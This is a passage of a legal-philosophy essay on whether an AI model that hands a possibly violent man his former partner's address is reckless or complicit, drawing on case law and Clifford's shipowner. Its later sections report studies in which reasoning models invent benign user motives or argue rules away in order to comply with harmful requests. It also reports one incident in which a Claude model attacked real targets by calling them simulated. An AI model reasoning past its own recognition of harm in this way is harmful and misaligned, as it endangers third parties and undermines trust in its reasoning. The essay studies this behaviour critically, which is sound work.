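Shortly before seven in the morning on 25 August 2010, Jacob Humphreys was driving fourteen children to school in a minibus near Cape Town. Cars were queuing at a level crossing, where red lights were flashing. He overtook them in the lane for oncoming traffic and drove round the lowered barrier, and a train hit the minibus. Ten children died and four were seriously injured. Humphreys was a retired railway worker who had driven the same route for nearly ten years.

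The trial court convicted Humphreys of ten murders and four attempted murders and imposed an effective sentence of twenty years. In *Humphreys v The State* (2013), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal divided *dolus eventualis* into two questions, whether he had foreseen that his passengers might die and whether he had reconciled himself to that possibility. The judges had no doubt that he had foreseen it. The lights and barriers were there because a collision with a train could kill, and the judges compared denying such foresight to denying that a stab wound in the chest may be fatal.

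Reconciliation was harder to prove. The trial court had found that Humphreys appreciated the possible consequences and went ahead, "reckless as to these consequences". The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa thought the word "reckless" had misled the trial court. South African judges had sometimes called this second element recklessness in earlier cases. An appeal judge, Jansen, had warned in *S v Ngubane* (1985) that in this context the word meant consenting to the consequence or taking it "into the bargain", not recklessness as English and American lawyers use the term. Humphreys was plainly reckless in the English and American sense. That left open whether he had taken the deaths into the bargain or had thought the collision he foresaw would not happen.

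The judges gave two reasons for believing that he had thought the children would not be killed. The first was that if he foresaw that a train might kill them, he must have foreseen that it might kill him too. To find that he accepted their deaths, the court would have had to find that he accepted his own, and nothing suggested that he valued his life less than other people value theirs.

That argument needs a little more than the judges spelled out. Humphreys valued his life, so he did not want to die, but under the German formula a person can accept a result he does not want, and people do sometimes gamble with their lives. The inference is persuasive mainly because he had so little to gain. Few people would knowingly accept a serious chance of death to avoid waiting for a train, so a man who drives round the barrier to save that time probably thinks he will get across. A German court would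 also want to know what sort of collision he pictured, as it did with H, though it is hard to imagine a driver picturing a train hitting his minibus and expecting light injuries.

The other reason was Humphreys's past experience. Two of the surviving children testified that he had made the same manoeuvre successfully twice before. The barrier came down about a minute before the train arrived, and crossing the line took far less than that. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa inferred that he probably thought he could do it again. Humphreys denied the earlier crossings, and claimed that he remembered nothing of the crucial moments and had acted unconsciously. He never testified that he had trusted he would get across. The court inferred that trust from the circumstances, including facts that the prosecution had presented and he had disputed.

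The court replaced the murder convictions with ten convictions for culpable homicide, the South African offence of negligent killing, and set aside the convictions for attempted murder because nobody can intend to be negligent. It reduced his sentence to eight years. The judges still described his conduct as the most reprehensible degree of negligence, made far worse because parents had entrusted their children to him.

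How clear the South African distinction is remains open to question. Carstens, in *Revisiting the relationship between dolus eventualis and luxuria*, thinks that *Ngubane* itself clouded it, because the court there held that proof of intention does not rule out negligence on the same facts. (*Luxuria* is the Latin name for conscious negligence.)

### Signs of trust in the running case

H and Humphreys both drove past red lights knowing that someone might die, and a court applying the Model Penal Code could call both at least reckless. The German judges found no trust in H's case, while the South African judges thought trust was the most probable explanation of what Humphreys did. The facts they relied on can help distinguish trust from hope in other cases. No court has applied them to an AI assistant, so what follows extrapolates from cases about drivers. It covers only the assistant's attitude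 to the harm, not the separate rules on when a helper is liable for another person's crime.

A 20% risk of violence is not wholly remote, so an assistant that gives out the address has the foresight that both systems require. A high risk also makes a claim of trust less believable. We would not say that a mechanic trusts brakes that he thinks have a one-in-five chance of failing, even though they will probably work. A defender could object that the South African judges asked only whether Humphreys may have thought that the collision would not happen, and that the assistant thinks the same about the violence. But Humphreys seems to have discounted the danger because he expected to beat the train, whereas the assistant still puts the risk at 20% when it answers. It is uncertain whether a South African court would accept "it probably will not happen" as "it will not happen". A German court would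 be less likely to, because it looks for serious trust.

Past experience helps only if it resembles the present case. BVerfG recounts that the trial judges in Berlin did not count H's earlier races in his favour, although nobody had been harmed in them, because he had driven up to 100 km/h slower. An assistant may have given out many addresses without learning of any assault, but most of those requests will have come from people sending parcels or looking up old friends. They are weak evidence of what a man who has threatened revenge on his former partner will do. Experience with that particular man would be much better evidence. Humphreys also knew that his earlier crossings had succeeded, because he had survived them, whereas an assistant usually never hears what a user did next and so cannot treat the absence of bad news as a record of success.

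H's lack of control was the decisive point against his belief in his own driving. Humphreys at least chose when to enter the crossing, and believed he had time to clear it. The assistant's influence more or less ends when it sends the address. It cannot take the address back or protect the woman, and the rest depends on the man. As far as control goes, the assistant is closer to H at the junction than to a driver who can still brake. One might answer that people are normally entitled to rely on others not to commit crimes, and German courts do have a special rule for ordinary business help to offenders.

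Neither driver took a precaution that could have supported trust. H accelerated, and Humphreys went round a barrier that other people had put there to protect him. But the lack of a precaution does not by itself prove acceptance. In the passage from *Ngubane* that the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa quoted, Jansen gave an unreasonable failure to take preventive steps as an example of negligence. A good precaution can reduce the risk and also give the agent something to rely on. An assistant that suggests a solicitor's letter and withholds the woman's address can trust that its answer won't lead the man to her home.

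Danger to oneself was central in both countries, but the assistant cannot offer it as evidence of trust, because if the man turns violent, the woman suffers and the assistant does not. Humphreys's judges could infer from his driving on that he expected to survive. The assistant's answer does not support a similar inference that it expected the woman to be safe. The clerk at the enquiry desk is in the same position. This does not show that either of them accepted the harm, since the BGH treats danger to oneself as one possible sign of trust among others. But their trust has to rest on what they know about the man.

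H stood to lose what he wanted if things went wrong, and the BGH still found that he had accepted the risk of a crash. An assistant might likewise be found to have accepted a risk even if it had something else at stake, such as a desire for its help to do good or the prospect that its developer could retrain it after a scandal. The threat of later correction is an even weaker sign of trust that the harm will not occur, because an agent can expect to escape correction even when it does, for instance if nobody traces the address back to the conversation.

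But the stronger a person's drive towards his goal, the readier a court may be to find that he accepted the harm to others. In BGH (2021), where a driver was fleeing from the police, the court held that a strong will to escape can in some circumstances be a decisive sign of accepting a death. The assistant only wanted to be useful, and a defender could fairly say that such a mild motive makes it less likely that the assistant resigned itself to an assault. Yet the assistant also risked an assault for little gain. In Humphreys's case, the small gain suggested trust because he was risking his own life. When only another person is in danger, a small gain may just as well suggest that the agent gave that person's safety too little weight.

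Taken together, these signs would probably lead a German court that looked only at the assistant's attitude to find that it had resigned itself to the harm, despite its hope. In the variant where the man has talked things over with his brother and agreed to post his former partner's belongings, the court would have a factual basis to find conscious negligence instead. It might not find even that, because relying on good evidence for an ordinary purpose can be reasonable.

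Trust must also concern the harm that occurs. Suppose the assistant is confident, with good reason, that the man would never kill his former partner, but thinks he might well hit her. By the BGH's reasoning about cars and lorries, its confidence about killing would not reduce its blame if he hit her.

### Whether the rule favours optimists

Two drivers approach the same crossing at the same speed, and both know that a train may be coming. One is cheerful and sure that he will make it, while the other sees the danger clearly, feels sick about it and drives on anyway. If trust reduces intent to negligence, the cheerful driver is guilty of a lesser crime than the driver who judged the danger accurately, because he thinks too well of his chances. The same problem arises for assistants. A developer could train one to think the best of its users and another to estimate risks soberly. If both gave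 out the same address, the sober one would appear to have the worse state of mind.

The usual reply is that trust needs a basis in fact. H was extremely optimistic, but his optimism did not excuse him, because he could not see into the side street and knew he would be unable to stop. His trial judges looked for facts on which he could have based serious trust and found none. An assistant that trusts every user, regardless of what they write, is in no better position than H.

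This reply works better in Germany than in South Africa. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa said it did not matter that Humphreys's confidence was misplaced, because even misplaced confidence is inconsistent with having accepted the deaths. His confidence had some basis in two successful crossings and a one-minute margin, but the judges used those facts as evidence that he was really confident and did not require them to justify his confidence. On that approach, a defendant with no good reason for his trust could escape a finding of intent if the court believed the trust was sincere. The German formula is ambiguous on the same point, because "seriously and not just vaguely" describes how firmly a person trusts, which is not quite the same as how good his reasons are.

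Courts have some excuse for not making a good basis for trust a strict condition. If they did, they would have to say that a foolish man accepted a death he was convinced would never happen, which is a strange use of "accepted". The optimist is still punished, as Humphreys's eight-year prison sentence shows.

We have less reason to tolerate the difficulty when assigning moral blame. We don't have to choose between murder and culpable homicide, so we can agree that the groundless optimist did not accept the harm and still blame him heavily for having no grounds. The facts that support trust should reduce an assistant's blame because they are reasons to think that the woman is safe, and another careful agent could check them. Confidence based only on wanting the man to be harmless protects her no more than hope does.

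## When hope turns into a belief that the user is harmless

The hopeful assistant is still aware of its 20% estimate. But people who badly want something to be true sometimes form a wishful belief, one they hold because they want it to be true, against or beyond the evidence. A person who believes there is no danger lacks the awareness that recklessness requires, so a wishful belief looks like a much better defence than a hope, even though it has no better basis.

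### Clifford's shipowner

W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, opened *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy and thinks he should perhaps pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of these doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect so many poor families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He reaches a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that the ship is safe, wishes the passengers well as they leave, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

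Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths. He accepted that the belief was sincere but thought this did not excuse the owner, who "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He judged the owner just as guilty in a second version of the story, in which the ship arrives safely.

In a similar variant of the running case, the assistant starts from its usual 20% estimate of the chance of violence. It then reasons that people often say "will pay" when they only mean money, that the man probably wants to send her a bill or return her things, and that it would be unfair to treat an upset man as a criminal. By the time it gives him the address, its estimate has fallen to one in a thousand, though he has told it nothing new. The assistant now sincerely believes that he is harmless. The question is whether that sincerity defeats the charge of recklessness.

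### If only the moment of answering counts

The simplest view is that an assistant is less to blame if its hope has turned into a belief that the user is harmless. The timing rule from the Berlin race case can help a defendant who has stopped seeing a danger as well as one who has not yet seen it. On this view, the assistant is only negligent, because it no longer saw a substantial risk when it answered.

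The Model Penal Code gives this reply some support. Section 2.02(7) covers people who avoid finding out an incriminating fact, such as a courier who never looks inside the suitcase. It treats awareness of a high probability that the fact exists as knowledge, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The rule concerns existing facts, not future results, so it does not decide the assistant's case. But under its wording, a courier who sincerely believes the suitcase contains nothing illegal does not count as knowing otherwise, even if he was glad to believe it.

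The assistant would have to persuade itself very thoroughly to benefit. If its reasoning had lowered the estimate only to 2%, it would still have been aware of a risk of serious injury, and the man had given no good reason for taking it. However, an invented story about the user can also supply a reason. If the assistant assumes that he wants to return her belongings, the risk looks smaller and giving him the address seems to serve a respectable purpose.

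The main objection is that this reply makes the persuaded assistant less blameworthy than one that kept the 20% in mind and answered anyway. Both began with the same evidence and the same estimate, and both sent the address. The only difference is that the persuaded assistant talked itself out of its doubt, which hardly seems a reason to blame it less. The result is even odder if negligence is not culpable at all, as Alexander and Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability*. The persuaded assistant would then not be to blame for answering, unless it had done something wrong earlier.

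A defender could say that agents must be free to change their minds. A clerk who is alarmed by an angry customer, then thinks it over and decides that he is only angry, has often reasoned well. But that is a good reason to ask how the assistant came to believe the user was harmless, a question we would have to ignore if only the moment of answering counted.

### Blame for silencing the doubt

In *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith (1983) analyses cases in which people do wrong out of ignorance that is their own fault. In one example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He does not know of the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the "benighting" act, in which people fail to improve their knowledge or make it worse, from the later act they do in ignorance. The doctor's benighting act was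 leaving the journal unread, and the shipowner's was stifling his doubts.

This explains how the shipowner can be sincere and still guilty of more than carelessness. He was aware of the danger while he was persuading himself that the ship was safe. If he also saw that he might end up sending it out unrepaired, he consciously took that risk when he set his doubts aside, even if he believed it was safe by the time it sailed.

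The persuaded assistant fits this account well. When it began to argue, it put the chance of violence at 20%, and it knew that it was deciding whether to hand over the address. Suppose it thought there was a 90% chance that its reasoning would lead it to send the address. It then foresaw an 18% risk of violence (0.9 × 20%). An assistant that sends the address without arguing foresees a 20% risk, so the persuaded assistant gains very little by persuading itself.

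People who deceive themselves seldom notice that they are doing it. Clifford stipulated that his shipowner had "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his belief, but a real owner might have thought he was weighing the evidence fairly. His benighting act, the earlier act that left him ignorant, may then have been no worse than negligent, and tracing his later fault back to it would not show anything worse. Someone could say the same of the assistant, which may have taken its own reasoning for a fair assessment.

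This objection weakens the case against the assistant but does not defeat it. To be blamed, the assistant only had to see that someone might get hurt if it reached the wrong answer, and it did see that. It did not also have to recognise its reasoning as an excuse. It could have asked the man why he wanted the address before deciding in his favour, and it chose not to while it was still aware of the danger. It is more to blame if it also sensed that it was looking only for reasons to say yes.

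Philosophers also disagree about whether the agent is to blame only for the benighting act or for the later act as well. Suppose two assistants argue away the same doubt, but one loses its connection before it can send the address. They are equally to blame if only the benighting act counts, while the one that sent the address is more to blame if the later act counts too. Clifford's safe voyage does not settle this, because his shipowner sends the ship out in both versions. The dispute matters less, however, for an assistant that does answer, because it exposes the woman to the same danger it foresaw while arguing away the doubt.

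The criminal law has sometimes joined an earlier state of mind to a later act. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), the defendants struck a man as part of a plan to kill him, thought he was dead, and rolled him over a cliff to make the death look like an accident. He died of exposure at the bottom. They argued that they therefore had not meant to kill anyone when they left him there. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for many Commonwealth countries, upheld their murder convictions because it regarded what they did as one series of acts. The assistant's estimate, argument and answer follow one another within seconds, so treating them as one series is at least as natural. But the defendants were carrying out a plan, whereas the assistant never planned to deceive itself.

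### A mind not quite closed

Another possibility is that the assistant never entirely stopped seeing the danger. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man lost his temper with a public telephone and slammed down the handset so hard that it broke. He said he had not known he might damage it. The English Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for criminal damage, holding that a person is reckless if he acts deliberately while knowing of a risk or "closing his mind to the obvious fact" that there is one.

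To say that a defendant closed his mind to a risk suggests that he had at least glimpsed it. Even in *R v G*, the case of the boys who lit newspapers under a bin, Lord Bingham said that people would readily accept deliberately closing one's mind to a risk as culpable, as they would knowingly disregarding it.

Courts can easily misuse *Parker*, however, by inferring that a defendant closed his mind to a risk because the risk was obvious, when he may never have thought of it. English law went further in *R v Caldwell* (1982), where the House of Lords held that a person could be reckless if he gave no thought to an obvious risk. *R v G* abandoned that rule. To treat closing one's mind as worse than negligence, a court needs some evidence that the person noticed the risk.

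Kimberly Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) gives a more careful account of partial awareness. A driver who weaves through traffic may think only "this is dangerous", without picturing a child stepping into the road or a car pulling out, though he could name the dangers if asked. Ferzan argues that this driver can be reckless, because he knows he is doing something dangerous and chooses to carry on.

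An assistant would be opaquely reckless if it noted that the man's request was "sensitive", never spelled out what might happen to the woman, and sent the address. The persuaded assistant did spell out the danger, but then argued that it was not real. Whether it was still aware of the danger depends on how thoroughly it believed its own argument. One test is whether it relies on its new belief when it has nothing to gain by it, just as we might ask whether the shipowner would have let his own children sail. Suppose the woman asked the assistant whether she should worry about the man's messages, and it told her there was a one-in-five chance that he would come and hurt her. We would then have good reason to doubt that it ever really believed the chance was one in a thousand.

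These accounts can be combined. An assistant that is still partly aware of the danger when it answers is reckless in answering. If its belief that the user is harmless is wholly sincere, its main fault lies in how it suppressed its doubt, and that fault is close to recklessness if it knew what was at stake. An assistant that weighed the evidence in good faith but did so badly is negligent.

### Assessing a user's intent and excusing it

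Applying these distinctions requires a way to tell a fair reconsideration of the user's intent from an excuse for helping. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its classification of sentences from language models' reasoning traces. It uses the label "intent assessment" when a model considers what the user may want without reaching a justification for helping, and "intent rationalization" when the model attributes a benign motive to the user in order to justify helping. The test is whether the model has committed to an interpretation that permits it to help.

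"He may want to return her things, or he may want to confront her" would count as assessment, while "He is only sorting out some money, so I can help" would count as rationalisation. About 14% of the sentences in the study's 1,018 traces were assessment and about 1.4% were rationalisation. An earlier project had labelled all of these traces harmful or partly harmful. A language model assigned most of the sentence labels, after people had labelled 691 sentences, and the traces came from only four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

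The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether a charitable conclusion is justified. In the variant where the man has talked to his brother and agreed to post his former partner's belongings, an assistant could reasonably conclude that he means no harm and help him. This might still count as rationalisation under the test, because the assistant would have committed itself to an interpretation that permits it to help. That matters less for the collection itself, whose requests were harmful to begin with. For a doubtful request like the one in the running case, we also need to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

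If the assistant lowers its estimate of the risk without new information, that is a warning sign, though not a conclusive one. It might reasonably do so after remembering that most people who say someone "will pay" are talking about money. A stronger sign is that the assistant looks only for innocent explanations and stops as soon as it finds one. A fair assessment would also consider why a woman who owed the user money had moved without telling him where.

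### Reasoning models that invent a harmless user

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report that some language models reason much as the shipowner did. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace. Developers had made them by further training existing models, mostly on mathematics, science or code. This training was benign, but it greatly changed how the models responded to harmful requests.

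The test used 313 plainly harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard collection. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards, depending on the model. The threshold was low, since an answer could score 2 for a single useful detail in an otherwise unhelpful reply, but that cannot explain so large an increase.

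Yong and Bach then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find traces in which a model had reasoned past its own objections. They checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the traces GPT-5 flagged did contain this kind of reasoning, and it flagged 93% of the traces that contained it. Depending on the model, roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers came after such reasoning, so self-persuasion explains only part of the increase.

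In one example, a user asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request indicated this, and it answered on that basis.

In more than 85% of the flagged cases, the model had correctly reasoned in its trace that the request was harmful and illegal. This is the closest parallel to the shipowner, who had doubts before he became convinced. However, GPT-5's instructions defined the behaviour as excusing a request that the model clearly understood to be harmful, which partly explains the high figure. The figure shows that most flagged traces fit this definition, but it does not measure how often models that give harmful answers have noticed the harm.

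The 85% figure also covers excuses other than inventing a good motive for the user. Models treated requests as hypothetical or fictional, pointed to good effects that an answer might have, or speculated about legal exceptions. When Yong and Bach sorted a sample by hand, benign motives were among the most common excuses.

### Did the models still see the harm?

If we set aside whether a trace reveals a real state of mind, two of Yong and Bach's other experiments are relevant to whether the excuse removed the awareness of harm.

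In one of them, they added a question to each harmful prompt, asking the model whether the prompt was safe or unsafe. The models correctly answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. They could therefore still recognise the harm, which suggests that they complied for some reason other than ignorance. But the models answered without first writing an excuse, so the result does not show that they still recognised the harm after excusing it. Similarly, Clifford's shipowner could probably have told an inspector that old, often-repaired ships are dangerous, even on the day he felt sure his own was safe.

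In the other experiment, Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of one of the models, a small one called s1.1-7B, while it was reasoning. They first identified one pattern of activity that went with judging a request harmful and another that went with complying. They then measured how each changed across a sentence that contained an excuse. In 102 cases they had labelled by hand, the measure of perceived harm fell by 2.9 on average and the measure of compliance rose by 3.1. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both measures barely changed. The units have no everyday meaning, but the comparison is informative because the reasoning before that sentence was the same.

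Sentences that gave the user a benign motive lowered perceived harm more than any other kind of excuse, by 4.1. When the experimenters artificially raised perceived harm again after the excuse, the model refused more often. So the excuse seems to have affected the answer by changing how the model represented the request, rather than just justifying a decision the model had already made.

In a person, this would resemble the shipowner's sincere conviction more than a lie told to cover a known danger. Silencing the doubt earlier would also matter more, because awareness of the harm had weakened by the time of the answer. However, a lower reading does not mean all awareness was gone, and the measurements come from a single small model.

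Yong and Bach's explanation is that the reasoning training made the models more compliant in general. They found none of the usual excusing phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the data used to train s1.1, so the model had not simply copied them. A model's stronger tendency to comply plays a role similar to the shipowner's wish to save the cost of an overhaul, and reasoning gives that tendency more opportunity to influence the answer. Yong and Bach also use their explanation to account for an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models became much safer when they had to answer without thinking first.

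That finding is a reason to distrust reflection only when the person reflecting will accept just one conclusion. A person who answers at once can also be reckless, and the assistant in the running case has to think about the man's words to see any danger in them.

### Excuses that do not decide the answer

A small amount of safety training largely corrected the behaviour. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original base, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to its 1,000 science and technology problems. The model's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from about 80% to about 5%, and its performance on reasoning tests did not suffer. It still gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on one collection of prompts designed to trick it, down from about 91%.

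About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still came with a trace that contained one of these excuses. The model might suppose that the user had a good motive and refuse anyway. Yong and Bach attribute this to a weaker tendency to comply.

Clifford considered a similar objection, that the shipowner's act was wrong but his belief was not. An owner who was certain that his ship was sound could still think it his duty to have her examined. Clifford agreed with this in part, but he thought that a man with a strong belief on one side could not investigate fairly. The retrained model gives the objection some support, since an agent can entertain a charitable story about someone without relying on it when another person's safety is at risk.

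An assistant is not to blame merely because its reasoning trace contains an excuse for the user. Suppose a man asks for a woman's address and the assistant thinks, "perhaps he only wants to return her things." If it then withholds the address, it has not put her in danger. If it asks him what he wants to return and whether she is expecting it, the charitable thought has led it to check. The assistant is at fault when it relies on that thought instead of checking when it easily could have.

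### Excuses about rules

A person can also ignore a moral objection by deciding that the relevant rule does not apply. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied excuses of this kind in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained copies of the model to follow a constitution of five rules, one of which forbade helping anyone cause serious harm. They then further trained both the copies and the original, rewarding harmful answers to requests in a particular style.

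By the end, the copies answered such requests harmfully almost as often as the original model did. In 92% of the copies' harmful answers, though, the preceding reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original. The original often gave no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary technical problem. The paper's title comes from a trace containing the excuse that the object in the request was only a small weapon.

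These figures concern excuses about rules, not about users, and the difference matters for blame. Suppose the clerk at the enquiry desk decides that her office's privacy policy protects only current customers, and that the former partner is not one. She may now feel free to give out the address, but she is no more confident that the man is harmless. Her estimate is still 20%, so the excuse does not make her any less reckless. The case of an assistant that persuades itself that the man only wants to return some belongings is harder, because the assistant has changed its view of the danger.

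The two kinds of excuse overlap a little in the study. If a trace recast the request as a benign act, such as self-defence or research, the language model that sorted the traces also counted that trace as arguing that the rules did not apply. Some of the 92% may therefore have involved a more innocent view of the user's actions, but Khursheed and colleagues do not report how many.

The copies often saw a problem with a request and then found reasons to dismiss it. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. Under the Model Penal Code's test, that awareness counts against the copies. On Duff's theory, the original may be no better, since failing to notice that a request could hurt someone can itself show indifference. The copies' excuses also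 had the practical advantage of being visible in the reasoning, so a developer watching for them could have seen that something was wrong.

### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments show that some models can generate reasoning that dismisses a danger they have already identified. They provide much less evidence about how often a leading commercial assistant would do so. The models in all three studies had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and other language models did most of the judging. Khursheed and colleagues studied a single model and describe their training as very contrived because it directly rewarded the behaviour they wanted to examine.

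Some evidence also comes from a more capable system. Khursheed and colleagues cite an assessment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of an incident in which a Claude model justified continuing to attack real targets by arguing that they were simulated. Like the shipowner, the model excused itself with a claim about the facts, and its claim implied that there were no victims. One incident cannot show how common such reasoning is.

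The prompts also differ from the running case. Yong and Bach chose unambiguously harmful requests, so an innocent explanation was nearly always far-fetched. A man who asks for his former partner's address may well have an innocent reason, and the assistant thinks it 80% likely that he will do nothing violent. Not every charitable reading of his message is therefore self-deception. The assistant goes wrong when it stops counting the 20% chance of violence because the innocent explanation is more likely, even though it has no new reason to dismiss that chance.

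## Relying on another person's free choice not to offend

The assistant in the running case will not hurt anyone itself. If the woman is harmed, it will be because the man decided to harm her, and he has time to decide otherwise after reading the answer. "I hope he won't" may therefore mean that the assistant left the decision to the man, whose decision it was, and was not merely wishing for good luck.

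In a comparable case, a caretaker asks an assistant to switch an old boiler back on remotely. The day is warm, and the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the boiler will burst and injure a tenant, but it switches the boiler on to oblige him, hoping that it will hold. The estimate, the possible injury and the hope are the same as in the running case, but here the danger comes from a machine. Hardly anyone would think that the hope makes switching on the boiler less reckless. If the assistant that gave out the address deserves less blame, the reason must be that the man could choose not to offend.

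### When another person's act breaks the chain of causation

Lawyers treat people's choices differently from the workings of a machine. A free and deliberate act by someone who understands the situation usually breaks the chain of causation between an earlier person's act and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give the example of a man who throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. He has caused the forest fire if a breeze spreads the flames to the forest, but if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours paraffin on them, the stranger has caused it.

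The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the dead man, an adult who knew what he was taking, had freely chosen to inject it. The rule does not apply to people who act under threat or in ignorance. An assistant that told a user a poison was sugar could not defend itself by citing his free choice to stir it into his wife's tea.

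In the running case, then, a criminal court would probably say that the man caused the injury and the assistant did not. But an accuser can charge the assistant with recklessness without claiming that it caused anything, because recklessness concerns the risk that the assistant saw when it answered. The assistant's 20% estimate of that risk is already an estimate of what the man will freely choose, so his freedom isn't a reason to ignore the risk.

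American civil law has a similar rule. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an open counter cannot put all the blame on a burglar who uses them, because the risk of burglary is the reason to guard keys.

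Under the criminal law doctrine of complicity, someone who intentionally helps or encourages a crime is guilty of it too. In *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), the American legal scholar Sanford Kadish explains that a separate doctrine is necessary because we regard a person's voluntary act as his own and not as an effect of what somebody else did. A man who hands a murderer a gun has therefore not caused the murder in the ordinary legal sense, and without complicity a court could not convict him of it. In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court similarly justifies the doctrine by saying that the helper shares the culpability because he assisted or encouraged the offence.

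Complicity requires much less than causation. The court said that prosecutors need not prove that the help made any difference to the crime, so the assistant could not defend itself merely by saying that the man would have found the address anyway. But earlier help does not always make the helper an accomplice. In a case from 1672, three men rode out to commit robbery, and one turned down another road before the other two robbed someone. The law did not treat him as their accomplice. Likewise, if the man threw the address away, then met his former partner by chance a year later and attacked her, it would be artificial to say that the assistant had helped him.

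### What a supplier has to know and intend

English law once relied more on probability to decide who was complicit in a crime. Sir Michael Foster, an eighteenth-century judge whom the court quotes, wrote that a person who advises a robbery is also guilty of a killing that was a probable consequence of it. Nineteenth-century judges required more than probability. In an 1831 case, two men went out to steal apples and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to convict the other man of the assault only if the two had set out with a common purpose of violently resisting arrest. Even Foster's rule applied only to people who had advised a crime, and the assistant has not advised one.

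To convict someone of aiding a crime, modern courts generally require that he intended to help, but he need not have wanted the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator found that a lorry was overloaded. He told the driver, but then gave him the ticket for the load and let him drive away. The Coal Board, his employer, was convicted of aiding the driver's offence and lost its appeal. One of the judges, Devlin, said that a man who sells a gun for a murder "may be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still be guilty of aiding it. Even if he cares only about the money, he has deliberately supplied the weapon. A seller who hoped that the victim would survive would have no better defence.

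Devlin's seller knows what the gun is for, and the weighbridge operator could read the excess weight on his scales, but the assistant has no comparable knowledge. A person can be an accomplice without knowing every detail of the planned crime. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a man who guided a car to an inn in Northern Ireland. He was an accomplice because he knew that the men in the car were going to attack the inn, even though he didn't know whether they would use guns or a bomb. The assistant, however, doesn't know whether its user plans any violence at all.

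Even knowing about another person's crime may not be enough to make someone liable in an American court. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California Court of Appeal case, the defendant ran a telephone answering service and admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them", he told the police. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, which required both knowledge of the crime and an intent to further it. The court thought his knowledge was clear but the evidence of intent was too weak to support the charge.

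The court described three situations in which a jury may infer a supplier's intention from his knowledge. He may have a stake in the crime, like a landlord who charges a prostitute an inflated rent. His goods may have no honest use, like marked cards. Or he may sell far more than any lawful customer could need, as when a drug wholesaler sold a small-town doctor more than 300 times the morphine the doctor normally required. Lauria had charged ordinary prices for an ordinary service, and only nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes.

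The court thought that for serious crimes, knowledge alone might be enough for guilt, as when someone sells petrol knowing that the buyer will make firebombs, though it left open whether this holds for every felony. An assault on the former partner would be far more serious than prostitution, which was a misdemeanour. But unlike the petrol seller, the assistant doesn't know that the crime will happen and only thinks it possible.

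A supplier without such knowledge can rely on what the California Court of Appeal called the "normal assumption" that his customers are obeying the law. In the supplier cases, this assumption is the closest thing to a legal basis for the assistant's hope. Lauria could not rely on it because he had admitted knowing that some of his customers were breaking the law. The assistant is somewhere between Lauria and a shopkeeper with no reason for suspicion. It does not know that the man will commit a crime, but it can't assume he is law-abiding after estimating a one-in-five chance that he will hurt someone.

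*Attorney-General v Able* (1984) involved that kind of uncertainty. An English society that campaigned for voluntary euthanasia sent its members a booklet about suicide. Some members wanted it only for reassurance, and others might act on it. Helping someone commit suicide was an offence, although suicide itself was not. The Attorney General, who had evidence linking fifteen suicides to the booklet, asked the High Court to declare that supplying it to people known to be considering suicide was unlawful.

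Mr Justice Woolf refused. He held that supplying the booklet could be an offence, but only if the supplier intended someone considering suicide to use it and be helped or encouraged by it, and a reader was in fact helped or encouraged by it to attempt suicide. Awareness that some unknown reader might act on the booklet would not be enough. Showing that the reader would have attempted suicide anyway would not be a defence. The Criminal Bar Association (2016), which represents barristers in England and Wales, cites *Able* for this last point about crimes in general.

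*Able* would help a defender of the assistant, but the booklet went to many readers about whom the society may have known very little, while the assistant is answering one man whose own words made it suspicious. The people who might die after reading the booklet had also asked for it, whereas the former partner had no part in the man's request.

### Everyday help in German law

German law reaches similar results in a different way. It requires a helper to act intentionally, but *dolus eventualis* is normally enough, so a helper who foresees the crime as possible and resigns himself to it can be guilty. Without exceptions, this rule could make many people criminals for doing their ordinary jobs. A taxi driver could be convicted if he suspects that his passenger may be on his way to beat someone up, accepts that possibility, and drives on.

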